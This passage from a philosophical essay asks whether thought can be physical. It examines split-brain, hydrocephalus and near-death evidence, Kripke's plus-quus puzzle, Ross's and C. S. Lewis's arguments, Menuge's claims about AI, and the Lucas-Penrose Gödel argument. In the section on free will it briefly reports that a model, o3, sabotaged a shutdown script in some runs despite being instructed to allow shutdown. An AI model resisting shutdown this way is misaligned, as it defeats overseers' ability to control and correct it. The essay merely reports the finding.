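| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

BT showed no sign of division in any task. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the surviving fibres to carry only vision. All four patients still had the deeper pathways, so these alone could not explain why BT did better than the other three. Using brain scans, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that activity in the two halves remained widely coordinated in patients with a remnant of the corpus callosum and was badly disrupted in those without one.

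Egnor can accept the results for touch, since he thinks perception is physical. A visual task is harder for him to explain. An experimenter held up fingers on both sides at once and asked whether the numbers were the same. BT was right 9 times out of 10 and NR only 4, which is no better than guessing. Whether two numbers are equal is an abstract question, and each half of NR's brain had received one of the numbers. If an immaterial intellect had access to both, it should have been able to answer. A follower of Aquinas could say that the brain must bring the two images together before the intellect can compare them, but then the intellect cannot be what unites the halves in the case of the violin and the palette.

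A better test would give each half of the brain a different number and ask patients for the sum, while recording eye and muscle movements to rule out cueing. If patients answered correctly and faster than the remaining fibres could carry the information, physicalists would have a serious result to explain.

### Compressed brains and missing brains

Hydrocephalus is a build-up of fluid in the brain's internal cavities. When it begins in infancy, the cavities can grow until the brain looks like a thin lining inside the skull. In the 1970s the British paediatrician John Lorber used the new brain scanners to examine people with this condition. *Long-term memory* reports that he studied 600 cases and judged that fluid filled 95 per cent of the skull in 60 of them. Half of those 60 had above-average IQs. The most famous was a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics, whose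 brain tissue seemed to be about a millimetre thick instead of the normal 4.5 centimetres.

Lorber admitted that he could not say whether the student's brain weighed 50 grams or 150. Even a thin layer can contain a lot of tissue if it covers a large surface. If the skull were a sphere with an inner radius of 7 centimetres, a lining 1 millimetre thick would have a volume of about 60 cubic centimetres, and one 5 millimetres thick would have nearly 290. Misreading a blurred scan by a few millimetres could therefore change the estimate almost fivefold.

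A later case is better documented, but the man's intelligence was less remarkable. A French civil servant, a married father of two, went to hospital with a weak left leg, and scans showed enormous fluid-filled cavities in his brain. *Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier, 2007) reports his IQ as 75, with scores of 84 for verbal ability and 70 for practical and visual tasks. About 95 per cent of people score higher than 75. Feuillet told New Scientist that the brain appeared to be reduced by more than 50 to 75 per cent, but that his team had not measured its volume.

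In hydrocephalus, much of the brain tissue that looks missing on a scan is compressed. Slow pressure pushes the tissue outwards and stretches it. Some of it dies, particularly the long fibres near the cavities, but many neurons can survive in the flattened cortex. The neuropsychologist Rex Jung, commenting on *"Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", Revisited* (2015), said that the brain often adapts to very slow damage, but that detailed testing would reveal deficits. Children with hydrocephalus also score lower on IQ tests, on average, than other children. The essayist Gwern reviewed the claims about Lorber's patients and found little that ordinary neuroscience could not explain.

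*Life without a brain* describes similar adaptation in a two-year-old rat, R222. The rat looked as healthy as the others in its group, but a scan happened to show that fluid had replaced much of its brain. The functions of the lost regions had moved to other parts of the brain. Few people would take this as evidence that the rat had an immaterial intellect.

Egnor accepts that people with hydrocephalus still have a cortex. His stronger example is hydranencephaly, in which children are born with most of both cerebral hemispheres missing. Many die within a year, but some have lived into their twenties or thirties. *What Do People Who Are Conscious But Lack a Cortex Demonstrate?* (O'Leary, 2026) quotes Egnor's description of a patient called Charlie, who lived to be seven and showed joy, sadness, fear and affection. Egnor argues that one conscious person without a cortex would refute nearly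 every current theory of consciousness. Novella denies that anyone without a cortex is conscious.

If Egnor is right about Charlie, theories that place all consciousness in the cortex are wrong. But Charlie had a brainstem, and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms already has a physicalist theory that places the source of consciousness there. Nothing in the description of Charlie involves abstract thought. Egnor himself attributes emotion to the brain and says that nobody walks without cortical tissue. Even if the intellect were immaterial and needed the brain only for images and movement, this case would not show the intellect working. A child with hydranencephaly who could do arithmetic would be a real exception, but nobody has described one.

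Egnor also cites patients who were diagnosed as being in a vegetative state but turned out to be aware (Mind Matters, 2025). In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked a woman with this diagnosis to imagine playing tennis and then walking around her house. The scanner showed activity in the same areas as in healthy volunteers. Her doctors had missed her awareness because they had misjudged how well her brain was working, and Owen discovered the mistake by recording her brain activity.

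### Near-death experiences

Some people whose hearts have stopped later describe leaving the body, meeting other beings, seeing a bright light or feeling deeply at peace. Without blood flow, a person loses consciousness within seconds, and the electrical activity detectable by scalp electrodes usually fades within about half a minute. If patients think clearly after that, the brain does not seem to be producing their thoughts.

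It is hard to know when the experience happened. A patient who wakes with a memory may have formed it as the heart stopped, during resuscitation or while recovering. Researchers have therefore tried to give patients something to perceive at a known time. The AWARE study, led by the critical care doctor Sam Parnia, put pictures on high shelves in hospital rooms, where only someone looking down from the ceiling could see them. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* summarises its results. Of 2,060 patients with cardiac arrest, 140 survived. Nine per cent had near-death experiences, and 2 per cent (two people) described seeing and hearing events from their own resuscitation. Both had been in rooms without a shelf.

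Parnia and his colleagues (2023) improved the design in AWARE II. During resuscitation, a tablet computer near the patient's head displayed images and headphones repeated the names of three fruits. Of 567 patients, 53 survived and 28 were well enough for an interview. Eleven had memories that suggested some consciousness. *The dying-moment dream hypothesis* reports that, of the eleven, six had a transcendent experience and three had something more like a dream. None of the 28 identified the image, and one identified the fruits.

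One correct answer among 28 people is weak evidence, and the person got it by hearing, while chest compressions were sending some blood to the brain. The most careful test so far has produced no verified case of someone seeing from outside their body. This does not refute the idea that minds leave bodies, because so few patients survived and most survivors did not report looking down on the room.

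AWARE II also recorded brain activity during resuscitation. Oxygen levels in the brain were very low, averaging 43 per cent, yet in some patients organised rhythms appeared as late as 35 to 60 minutes into the attempt. The study did not show that these patients were the ones who later reported memories, but it means we can't assume the brain is inactive throughout a long resuscitation. *Lapses of the Heart* adds that regions with no blood flow, low flow and increased flow may coexist for a while, so small areas could remain active.

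Brains can become more active shortly before death. In 2013 the neuroscientist Jimo Borjigin and her colleagues found a burst of coordinated fast rhythms in rats within 30 seconds of cardiac arrest. In 2023 they reported a similar surge in two of four comatose patients after doctors withdrew their ventilators. Both patients died, so no one knows whether they experienced anything.

In 2025 Charlotte Martial, a neuroscientist at the University of Liège, and her colleagues combined such findings into a model called NEPTUNE. In this model, falling oxygen and rising carbon dioxide disturb the brain's chemistry, and neurons release large amounts of transmitters such as serotonin, glutamate and the brain's own opioids. The researchers link some of these transmitters to calm and others to vivid images. They attribute the sense of leaving the body to disturbed activity where the temporal and parietal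 lobes meet, a region that helps locate the self in space. Martial told Nautilus that she does not think near-death experiences challenge what scientists know about physiology.

Bruce Greyson, a psychiatrist at the University of Virginia, has long objected to explanations of this type. He argues that a failing brain should produce confusion, whereas people often describe their thinking as unusually clear, and that hallucination cannot explain accurate reports of events in the room. The reported clarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can feel that they are thinking brilliantly when they are not. The accurate reports would be decisive if someone confirmed them under controlled conditions. NEPTUNE also relies largely on evidence from animals, drugs, fainting and brain stimulation. Scientific American's *Lifting the Veil on Near-Death Experiences* describes how Martial's team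 has begun to test NEPTUNE by recording the brain activity of patients in a hospital resuscitation room.

These reports also fit poorly with Egnor's philosophy. He says that a knife can divide perception because perception is material. On his account, perception depends on the brain, so a patient should not be able to see surgical instruments while the brain is inactive.

### Sudden lucidity in dementia

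Relatives and nurses sometimes describe a person with severe dementia who, after months without speaking sensibly, recognises everyone, talks normally for an hour and dies soon afterwards. This is called *terminal lucidity*, or *paradoxical lucidity* when death is not close. O'Leary's article for CBHD quotes the book's statement that in a study of 124 people with dementia, more than 80 per cent experienced a return of lucidity that observers reported as "complete remission".

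Alexander Batthyány and Greyson, who published the study in 2020, collected accounts from people who had witnessed lucid episodes in dementia, so the sample included only patients who had had one. The figure of 80 per cent describes how complete the recovery seemed in those cases, and doesn't show how many people with dementia ever have a lucid episode.

So many witnesses have described these episodes that they probably do occur. But the evidence lacks a test of the patient's memory and reasoning during an episode, and a recording of the brain before and during it. Without the test, a few warm and appropriate sentences may seem to a grieving family like a full recovery, and nobody can say without the recording that the brain was too damaged to produce them.

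Dementia kills some neurons and disrupts others, and some patients function much better on some days than on others. A temporary change in stress hormones, inflammation or medication might let a damaged network work better for a while, but this is a guess, because no one has demonstrated such a mechanism. Egnor and O'Leary also need a mechanism of this kind, because they hold that memory belongs to the brain. If a patient's memories return, their theory implies that the brain has recovered some of its function.

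### Telepathy and precognition

If people could read minds or sense the future, their thinking would use information that no known physical process delivers to the brain. In the 1950 paper that proposed his conversation test, Alan Turing called the statistical evidence for telepathy "overwhelming". He imagined a human player who guesses the suits of 400 playing cards and gets 130 right, while a machine gets about 104. Random guessing would average 100, with a standard deviation of 8.7, so the human's score would be more than three standard deviations above average. Turing suggested putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room".

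He was probably thinking of card-guessing experiments by the British mathematician Samuel Soal. In 1978 the statistician Betty Markwick showed that Soal had manipulated data in his best-known series.

The most prominent modern claim came from the American psychologist Daryl Bem, who in 2011 published nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Eight of the experiments gave statistically significant results. In the first experiment, 100 students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture's position at random only after the guess. When the picture was erotic, the students were right 53.1 per cent of the time instead of the expected 50.

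Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues published a large replication of that experiment in 2023. Before data collection began, parapsychologists and sceptics agreed on the design, and the researchers registered their analysis so that nobody could choose a favourable method afterwards. Across 37,836 trials with 2,115 participants, the success rate was 49.89 per cent, where chance would give 50 per cent. The standard error is about 0.26 percentage points, so if Bem's 53.1 per cent had been the true rate, the result should have been about 12 standard errors above chance.

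Bem and his colleagues had meanwhile combined 90 experiments on precognition and found a small positive effect overall. Such an analysis inherits any bias in which experiments researchers published and how they analysed them. The replication avoided both problems, so it deserves more weight. A confirmed effect would have given dualists the anomaly they lack, but it would not have shown that the mind is non-physical, since physicists might have looked for an unknown physical signal to explain it.

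### The nearest candidates

To show thinking without a working brain, a case would need recordings showing that the brain was inactive, including regions too deep for scalp electrodes to monitor well. It would also need evidence that the thought occurred during that period, and the thought would have to include information that the patient could not have guessed or learned before or afterwards. NYIT's *Conscious While Unconscious?* (2026) describes a scale with eight criteria for judging near-death reports that people say they have verified. Such a scale helps to compare old cases, but it cannot make up for missing brain recordings.

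Egnor regards an operation on the American singer Pam Reynolds as the best-verified case, according to Mind Matters' *A Neurosurgeon on Near-Death Experiences* (2025). In 1991 surgeons in Arizona cooled her to about 16°C, stopped her heart and drained the blood from her head to repair a swollen artery. Few patients' brains have been so clearly inactive. She later compared the surgeon's bone saw to an electric toothbrush and recalled someone saying that her blood vessels were too small.

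Both events took place before the surgeons stopped her circulation, when she was anaesthetised but her brain was still warm and active. Defenders of the case point out that her eyes were taped shut and that earphones were playing loud clicks, which makes it surprising that she heard so much. But anaesthetised patients do occasionally become aware, and sound can reach the inner ear through the skull, particularly the sound of a saw cutting into it. She also described meeting dead relatives, but nothing in the account shows whether this happened during the standstill or hours before or after it.

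The other leading case is a 57-year-old man in the first AWARE study. He accurately described people in the room and remembered an automated voice giving the instruction to shock the patient. Parnia's team used the defibrillator's timing to estimate that he had been aware for up to three minutes during the arrest. This case is better than Reynolds's because the automated voice can be used to time his awareness. But staff were resuscitating him at the time, and nobody was recording his brain activity. AWARE II later showed that organised brain activity can occur during resuscitation.

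So neither case shows verified cognition in a brain that instruments had shown to be inactive, and no other case in this literature comes closer. Surgeons still use deep cooling for some operations on the aorta, where they deliberately suppress the brain's electrical activity and already have monitors in place. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* examines whether researchers could look for awareness in these patients. To test intelligence rather than perception, researchers could play two numbers through headphones while the patient's circulation is stopped and later ask the patient for their sum.

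## The argument that abstract thought cannot be physical

The American philosopher James Ross argued for an immaterial intellect without using medical evidence, and his main example was also adding two numbers. In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), he argued that no physical process, in a brain or a computer, can really add. People do add, so he concluded that their thinking cannot be wholly physical.

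Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aquinas, is a leading defender of the argument. He bases it on abstract thought rather than consciousness. In *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013), he treats sensations and mental images as bodily, and only grasping concepts, judging and reasoning as immaterial. We understand the difference between a figure with 1,000 sides and one with 1,002, even though our mental pictures of them look the same. If the argument works, it bears directly on intelligence, unlike the zombie argument.

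### Ross's argument

In outline, the argument runs:

- Formal thinking always has a determinate form.
- No physical process has a determinate form.
- Formal thinking is therefore not a physical process.

Formal thinking is the kind of reasoning found in arithmetic and logic. A thought is determinate if there is an objective fact about which of several possible meanings it has (Feser 2017, *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*). This sense of "determinate" is unrelated to determinism.

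Ross points out that someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. Even a single act of adding therefore has a form that covers every pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody will ever add. Giving correct answers is not enough to count as adding. Ross imagines a device that hands over stored answers in sealed envelopes, which could give the same answers as addition without adding anything.

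He says the same about logic. *Modus ponens* is the rule that takes us from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". It is valid because it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If there were no fact about whether someone was using this rule or an unreliable one that had given the same results so far, there would be no fact about whether their reasoning was valid.

### Plus and quus

To show that physical processes lack a determinate form, Ross borrowed an example from the American philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a rival operation, "quus":

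> x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 52 and 3 | 55 | 55 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

There are 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. Even if you had added every pair, your answers would fit both plus and quus. A sceptic claims that by "plus" you always meant quus, so to be consistent you should answer 5 to 68 plus 57.

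Most people have added numbers larger than 57, but the sceptic can replace 57 with a number larger than any they have added. Remembering that you told yourself "I mean addition" does not help, because the sceptic can ask what you meant by "addition". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the sceptic grants you a perfect memory and agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. The sceptic asks what fact about you made your word "plus" stand for addition. Kripke thought that even an omniscient God could not find such a fact among those Kripke considered.

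Ross applied this to machines. Everything an adding machine ever does fits addition, but it also fits a rule that departs from addition only after the machine has worn out. One of Ross's rival rules agrees with addition for 10⁴⁰ years. Running the machine for longer would not settle which rule it follows, because two rules can agree on every input the machine receives and differ only in what it would have done with others. Ross concluded that the machine never adds, and only simulates adding.

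### Whether human thinkers escape the doubt

Kripke's sceptic was talking about people. If the doubt is sound, human thinking seems no more determinate than a machine's, and Ross loses the contrast he needs between the two. Kripke suggested, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we may say someone means addition when their answers agree often enough with their community's. Peter Dillard, a critic of Ross, thinks a physicalist could settle for a similar standard and count people as adding as long as their answers do not strike others as bizarre.

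Feser replies that denying that anyone really adds is self-defeating. To deny it, you must know how adding differs from quadding, and knowing this is already a determinate thought. You also need valid reasoning to argue for the denial. He also says that other people's reactions are a poor guide to logic. Beginners find it bizarre to argue that water is flammable because the sky is green and, if the sky is green, water is flammable. This argument is valid, although its premises are false. Many of them would accept the invalid argument that it must be raining because the streets are wet and rain makes the streets wet.

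This is a good answer to anyone who says that nobody ever adds. But a physicalist can agree that people add and ask how an immaterial intellect does it. Even in an immaterial intellect, meaning addition by "plus" would be one finite state of a finite mind, and Kripke asked how any such state could rule out every quus-like interpretation.

Feser answers that a concept has no nature apart from its meaning. The written word "circle" is also a pattern of ink, so we can ask what the ink stands for, but the concept of a circle is not a pattern of anything, so there is nothing to interpret. He argues that some signs must need no interpretation, because otherwise we could explain each sign only through another, without end.

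That may be a reason to believe in such states, but it does not explain how they cover infinitely many cases. A physicalist could leave just as much unexplained and say that some brain states simply mean addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes several philosophers who think that nobody can explain meaning in more basic terms, and notes that they can still accept that meaning supervenes on other facts. The philosopher Paul Boghossian denies that it does, arguing that if meanings are determinate, facts that do not already involve meaning cannot fix them. If he is right, physicalism is false even if there are no souls.

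### Whether something physical could fix the rule

*More on the Ross/Feser argument* (2013), a blog post, criticizes Ross for treating the calculator as a black box and inferring its function only from its inputs and outputs. Another way to find out what a calculator does is to examine its circuit. A circuit that quadded would need a part to check whether a number had reached 57, but a circuit that adds column by column has no such part and handles the 8 and 7 in 68 + 57 exactly as it handles them in 18 + 17.

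In *Can machines beg the question?* (2013), Feser answers a similar criticism from the physicist Robert Oerter by saying that Ross's claim covers all the physical properties of a system, not just its outputs. His main reason, which comes from Kripke, concerns malfunctions. When the circuit shows 125, it might be a working adder or a broken quadder whose checking part is missing. Physics describes what the circuit does, but only the designer's intentions make one result correct and another a fault. The circuit's physical properties also don't settle what its states mean. A logic gate that gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage stands for true, but "or" if low voltage does.

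Calculators get their functions from designers. Physicalists hold that nobody designed the brain, so they need some natural fact that makes an answer right or wrong, and they have proposed several.

The simplest answer is that you mean addition because you are disposed to answer with the sum. *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian's survey of the debate, calls Kripke's rejection of this idea especially controversial. One difficulty for the idea is explaining mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If dispositions fixed meaning, this person would be correctly performing a different operation, but we want to say that they are adding badly.

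A person's dispositions are also limited, since nobody is disposed to add two numbers too long to read in a lifetime. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian objects that the glass could break there without changing, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to handle the largest numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person given such a brain might also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but this does not mean that the person has the potential to do so now. The objection is weaker if the person can use pencil and paper, because adding larger numbers by columns takes more time and paper but not more brainpower.

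The philosopher David Lewis thought that some rules are more natural than others. Adding means doing the same thing however large the numbers get, while quadding means changing procedure when they reach 57. On his view, if nothing in you corresponds to that change, you are adding. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others object that we know what we mean without comparing how natural different rules are. That objection seems weaker, because people can know what they mean without knowing what makes them mean it.

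Biological function offers a standard of correctness without a designer. A heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning, because pumping is what hearts evolved to do. Feser answers with an example from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose dogs evolved a brain state that helps them get meat. That state would respond the same way to vegetable protein that looked, smelled and tasted like meat, so nothing in the dogs' evolution makes it stand for meat in particular. The example shows that usefulness alone leaves meanings vague. But arithmetic also involves following a procedure and being corrected by teachers. A physicalist could combine these with biological function, although nobody has shown that this would rule out every rival to addition.

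Dillard objects more directly with an invented process, "schmitosis", which is just like ordinary cell division for an enormous number of divisions and then produces cells with entirely different chromosomes. Every cell division so far fits both descriptions, but no one infers that cell division is not physical. Feser answers that a thought, unlike cell division, has a meaning that needs to be determinate.

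That reply does not remove the main weakness in Ross's argument, the step from a finite record to the physical facts as a whole. Ross says that two rules can differ only in what a machine would have done with other inputs. But physical laws, together with the machine's structure, settle much of what it would have done. Ross calls such laws idealisations, because no real object is a point mass or falls in a perfect vacuum. Yet an approximately true law can still exclude a sudden switch at 57. Physicalists still have a real problem explaining how matter comes to have exact meanings, but Ross's argument does not prove that matter cannot have them.

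Even if Ross were right, his argument would put little limit on what machines can do. He accepts that an adding machine gets the same results as we do, perhaps more reliably. A computer that simulated every kind of reasoning without actually reasoning could therefore still solve the problems that people solve.

### The argument from reason

An older argument concerns the causes of our beliefs. The best-known version is in *Miracles* (1947), by the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis. We stop trusting a belief if we learn that a brain tumour produced it. Lewis argued that if every belief comes from physical causes that have nothing to do with logic, we should distrust them all in the same way, including the belief that everything is physical.

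In February 1948 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, also a Christian, criticised this argument at a meeting of Oxford's Socratic Club. She argued that we distrust beliefs caused by tumours because we know that tumours tend to produce false ones. Physical causes in general are non-rational rather than irrational, and some may reliably lead to the truth. She also distinguished the causes of a belief, which explain how someone came to hold it, from its grounds, which are reasons for thinking it true. A complete account of what happened in a speaker's brain therefore cannot make a valid argument invalid.

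Lewis rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition, distinguishing two uses of "because." "Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster yesterday" gives a cause, while "Grandfather must be ill because he hasn't got up yet" gives a ground for believing he is ill, since staying in bed did not make him ill. Lewis now argued that in genuine reasoning, seeing that the premises support a conclusion must cause you to accept it. On this view, if your neurons would have produced the belief whatever the premises meant, you do not hold it for a reason.

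The American philosopher Victor Reppert developed this version in *C. S. Lewis's Dangerous Idea* (2003). Physicalists usually reply that the same event can have both a physical explanation and a rational one. A calculator shows 125 because of the currents in its circuits, and also because 125 is the sum of the numbers someone entered. These explanations are compatible because engineers arranged the circuits to follow arithmetic, and entering a different number would have changed the answer. Similarly, evolution and education could have arranged neurons so that understanding the premises is the brain activity that causes the belief.

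A defender of Lewis can answer that the calculator has no reasons of its own and that its states mean something only to us. The dispute is then over whether a physical state can have a meaning of its own, which Ross denied. In *From James Ross's Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2023), Reppert drew attention to Ross's central passage.

Alvin Plantinga bases his version on evolution. Natural selection favours behaviour that helps an animal survive, and he argues that false beliefs could produce such behaviour just as well as true ones. If each of 1,000 independent beliefs had an even chance of being true, the probability that at least 750 were true would be less than 10⁻⁵⁸. Anyone who believes that unguided evolution produced our minds would then have reason to distrust all their beliefs, including their belief in unguided evolution.

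Plantinga's calculation assumes that each belief is as likely to be false as true, independently of the others. He imagines an early human who wants to stroke a tiger and believes that the best way to stroke it is to run away. This mistake would save him once, but he would need another lucky mistake for each new danger, whereas true beliefs about tigers, cliffs and rivers help anyone who wants to stay alive. Natural selection gives us less reason to trust our beliefs about philosophy or higher mathematics, where people have to check their reasoning in other ways. Even if the argument worked, it would not show that the intellect is immaterial, because God could have guided the evolution of a wholly physical brain.

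### Menuge's five powers

Angus Menuge (2025), a philosopher at Concordia University Wisconsin, applies several of these ideas to AI in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*. He names five powers that he thinks are probably beyond any "adaptive physical system", meaning a physical system, such as a brain, that can find new patterns and respond in new ways. For each power, he makes a claim about performance and a claim about understanding. Researchers can test how well a system performs, but the results cannot settle whether it understands.

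| Power | Performance | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Insight into truth | Keeping a valid rule despite exposure to fallacies | Knowing why the rule is valid |
| Noticing an endless loop | Stopping and doing something else | Being aware of oneself as caught in it |
| Free will | Departing from instructions | Being the real source of the choice |
| Knowledge of necessary truths | Proving that a rule holds in every case | Seeing that it must hold |
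| Creativity beyond recombination | Producing an idea with no precursors | Grasping the concepts involved |

**Insight into truth.** Menuge predicts that a language model that had learned modus ponens would abandon it if someone retrained the model on fallacies, but a student who had followed the proof would not. Retraining probably would have that effect, but it changes the model's internal connections, so it is more like a brain injury than bad teaching. Delazer and Benke describe a patient who lost the concept of multiplication because of a tumour. A fairer test would be to show the model a long series of fallacies without changing its connections and see whether it still rejected them.

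Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) provide better evidence for Menuge in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They found that models were almost always right when adding numbers up to the length seen in training, but that their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They argue that the accuracy of a system that had learned the rule should decline gradually, as its memory came under strain. Many of the six remedies they examined from earlier research extended the range, but none eliminated the collapse.

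These models behaved somewhat like quadders, except that their limit was the length of their training examples rather than 57. This is a weakness in how they learn, but not all physical systems share it. An ordinary calculator adds by the same procedure up to the limit of its display. A language model can also write a short program to do a long sum, much as a person uses pencil and paper.

One of Menuge's colleagues put two entries in a book's index: "Infinite loop: see vicious circle" and "Vicious circle: see infinite loop". A reader gets the joke and stops, but a simple program following the entries would continue until something outside it stopped it. Menuge accepts that people cannot recognise every loop and that programmers can add software to detect some. But, following the philosopher J. R. Lucas, he says that adding this software makes a different machine, whereas a person who notices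 a loop remains the same person.

Unlike the simple program, a language model reads the index entries as text rather than as instructions for its processor to carry out. The same network can therefore describe the circle without following it, and it needs no added part to do so. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model trained mainly by rewarding correct answers had learned to stop partway through a problem and re-examine its earlier steps.

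Such systems do still get stuck. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models run a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that went wrong, including "meltdown" loops from which the models rarely recovered. But some of these models ran the business well most of the time, so the failures show unreliability rather than a limit on all physical systems.

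On free will, Menuge observes that people can always disobey an instruction. In May 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's model o3 had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 out of 100 runs, although it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. Menuge would not call this free will, because on his view a machine's behaviour is always the passive result of earlier events, so disobedience cannot be the test of free will.

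Menuge's evidence that people are different includes the psychiatrist Jeffrey Schwartz's treatment for obsessive–compulsive disorder. Patients learned to shift their attention when they felt an urge to repeat a pointless task, and after ten weeks their brain activity had changed. Menuge infers that an immaterial will changed the brain. But the patients' brains were active while they made the effort, and one part of the brain could have changed another. Menuge objects that no physical description of the brain implies that the brain has goals. This objection raises the question of meaning again.

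**Necessary truths.** Menuge argues that a system that learns from examples can conclude only that modus ponens has worked so far, not that it must always work. But there is a short way to check every case:

| P | Q | If P then Q |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| True | False | False |
| False | True | True |
| False | False | True |

"P" and "if P then Q" are both true only in the top row, where Q is also true, so the rule cannot fail, whatever sentences replace P and Q. Inferring P from Q and "if P then Q" is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It fails in the third row, where both premises are true but P is false. A computer can check the four rows, which are enough to test infinitely many arguments of each form. AI systems have also produced computer-checked proofs of much harder theorems. This leaves Menuge's claim that a machine that completes such a proof does not see why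 the conclusion has to be true.

Menuge accepts that AI can recombine existing ideas and explore a set of possibilities, but doubts that it can make a creative leap to something with no precursors. His examples don't clearly separate the two. He says that Leonardo da Vinci knew of flying creatures and machines, and wondered whether there could be a flying machine, which sounds like a combination of two familiar ideas. Einstein's curved space-time is a better example of changing the basic assumptions of a subject, but mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades earlier.

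Menuge also cites "model collapse", in which language models trained on their own output come to produce nonsense. In the best-known experiment, published by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in 2024, a ninth-generation model answered a prompt about architecture with a list of jackrabbits. The experiment shows what happens when a model recycles text without checking it. A system that can test its ideas can find new results. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which proposes programs and keeps those that score well, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

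Menuge could call this exploration. He proposes a harder test: an AI system would have to invent a coherent imaginary world using only what it could learn from the physical world through something like our senses. Tolkien, one of his examples of human creativity, would not have met that condition, because he took the names of his dwarves from an Old Norse poem. A fairer comparison would be to train a system only on what people had written before a major discovery and see whether it made the discovery.

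**Understanding.** Menuge could accept any result on these tests and still say that the system manipulates symbols without understanding them, as John Searle argued with his Chinese room. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the related view that the correct interpretation of any use of words depends on the speaker's intentions and other attitudes. On this view, if language models have no intentions, even a flawless proof from one would not mean anything by itself.

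Menuge's own argument is that propositions and numbers do not exist in space and time, so a physical system cannot interact with them and therefore could not understand logic. But things outside space and time are no more able to affect a soul than a physical system. Menuge says that the soul perceives them directly, without the senses, but does not explain how.

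## Mathematical insight, computability and quantum theories of the mind

Ross and Menuge could both accept that a machine gets every answer right and still deny that it understands. J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose went further, arguing from a theorem of logic that for any computer, a person can establish some truth of arithmetic that the computer cannot. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas was right, nobody could build a computer with all the cognitive abilities of a human being, even in principle.

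### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a computer can check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In his first incompleteness theorem of 1931, the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers.

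Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that "this is a proof of that formula" became a relation between numbers, much like "this number divides that one". He then constructed a statement of arithmetic, G, for which the system F can prove:

> G is true if and only if F does not prove G.

Suppose F proved G. Proofs in F can be checked within F, so F would also prove that a proof of G exists, and therefore that G is false. F would then prove both G and its negation. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

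Adding G to the axioms gives a stronger system, but *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) explains that this system has its own Gödel sentence. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind also cannot prove its own consistency.

### From the theorem to the mind

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied the theorem to machines. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Its steps are:

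- Everything that a given computer can establish about arithmetic is a theorem of some formal system F.
- If F is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G.
- A human mathematician can see that G is true.
- The computer therefore cannot do everything the mathematician can. Since this holds for every computer, the human mind is not a computer.

Lucas called a machine "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". This description fits even a neural network that learned from examples, because the network runs on a digital computer that changes state by fixed rules. A logician could in principle write those rules as axioms and derive each output from them.

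Lucas allowed that engineers might build a machine so complicated that his argument no longer applied to it. He would then say that they had created a mind.

### Whether anyone can see that G is true

Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this too. A person does better than F only by knowing that F is consistent, which F cannot prove. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, and it remains the main one.

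People do seem to know when simple systems are consistent. Nearly all mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and they can prove it from the stronger axioms of set theory. But a computer can give the same proof from those axioms. The argument works only if a person can see the consistency of a system rich enough to reproduce everything that human mathematicians can do, and people have been wrong about much simpler systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms on which the German logician Gottlob Frege, one of the greatest in history, had tried to base arithmetic.

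In a 1996 talk quoted in Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge*, Lucas tried to shift the burden of proof to anyone offering a mechanical model of the mind. He asked them whether the model was consistent, and dismissed it if they could not vouch for that. But a description of someone's mind could be correct even if nobody could confirm that it was consistent. A large language model is a computer program, even though its developers cannot vouch for the consistency of its output, which depends on billions of numbers that came from training.

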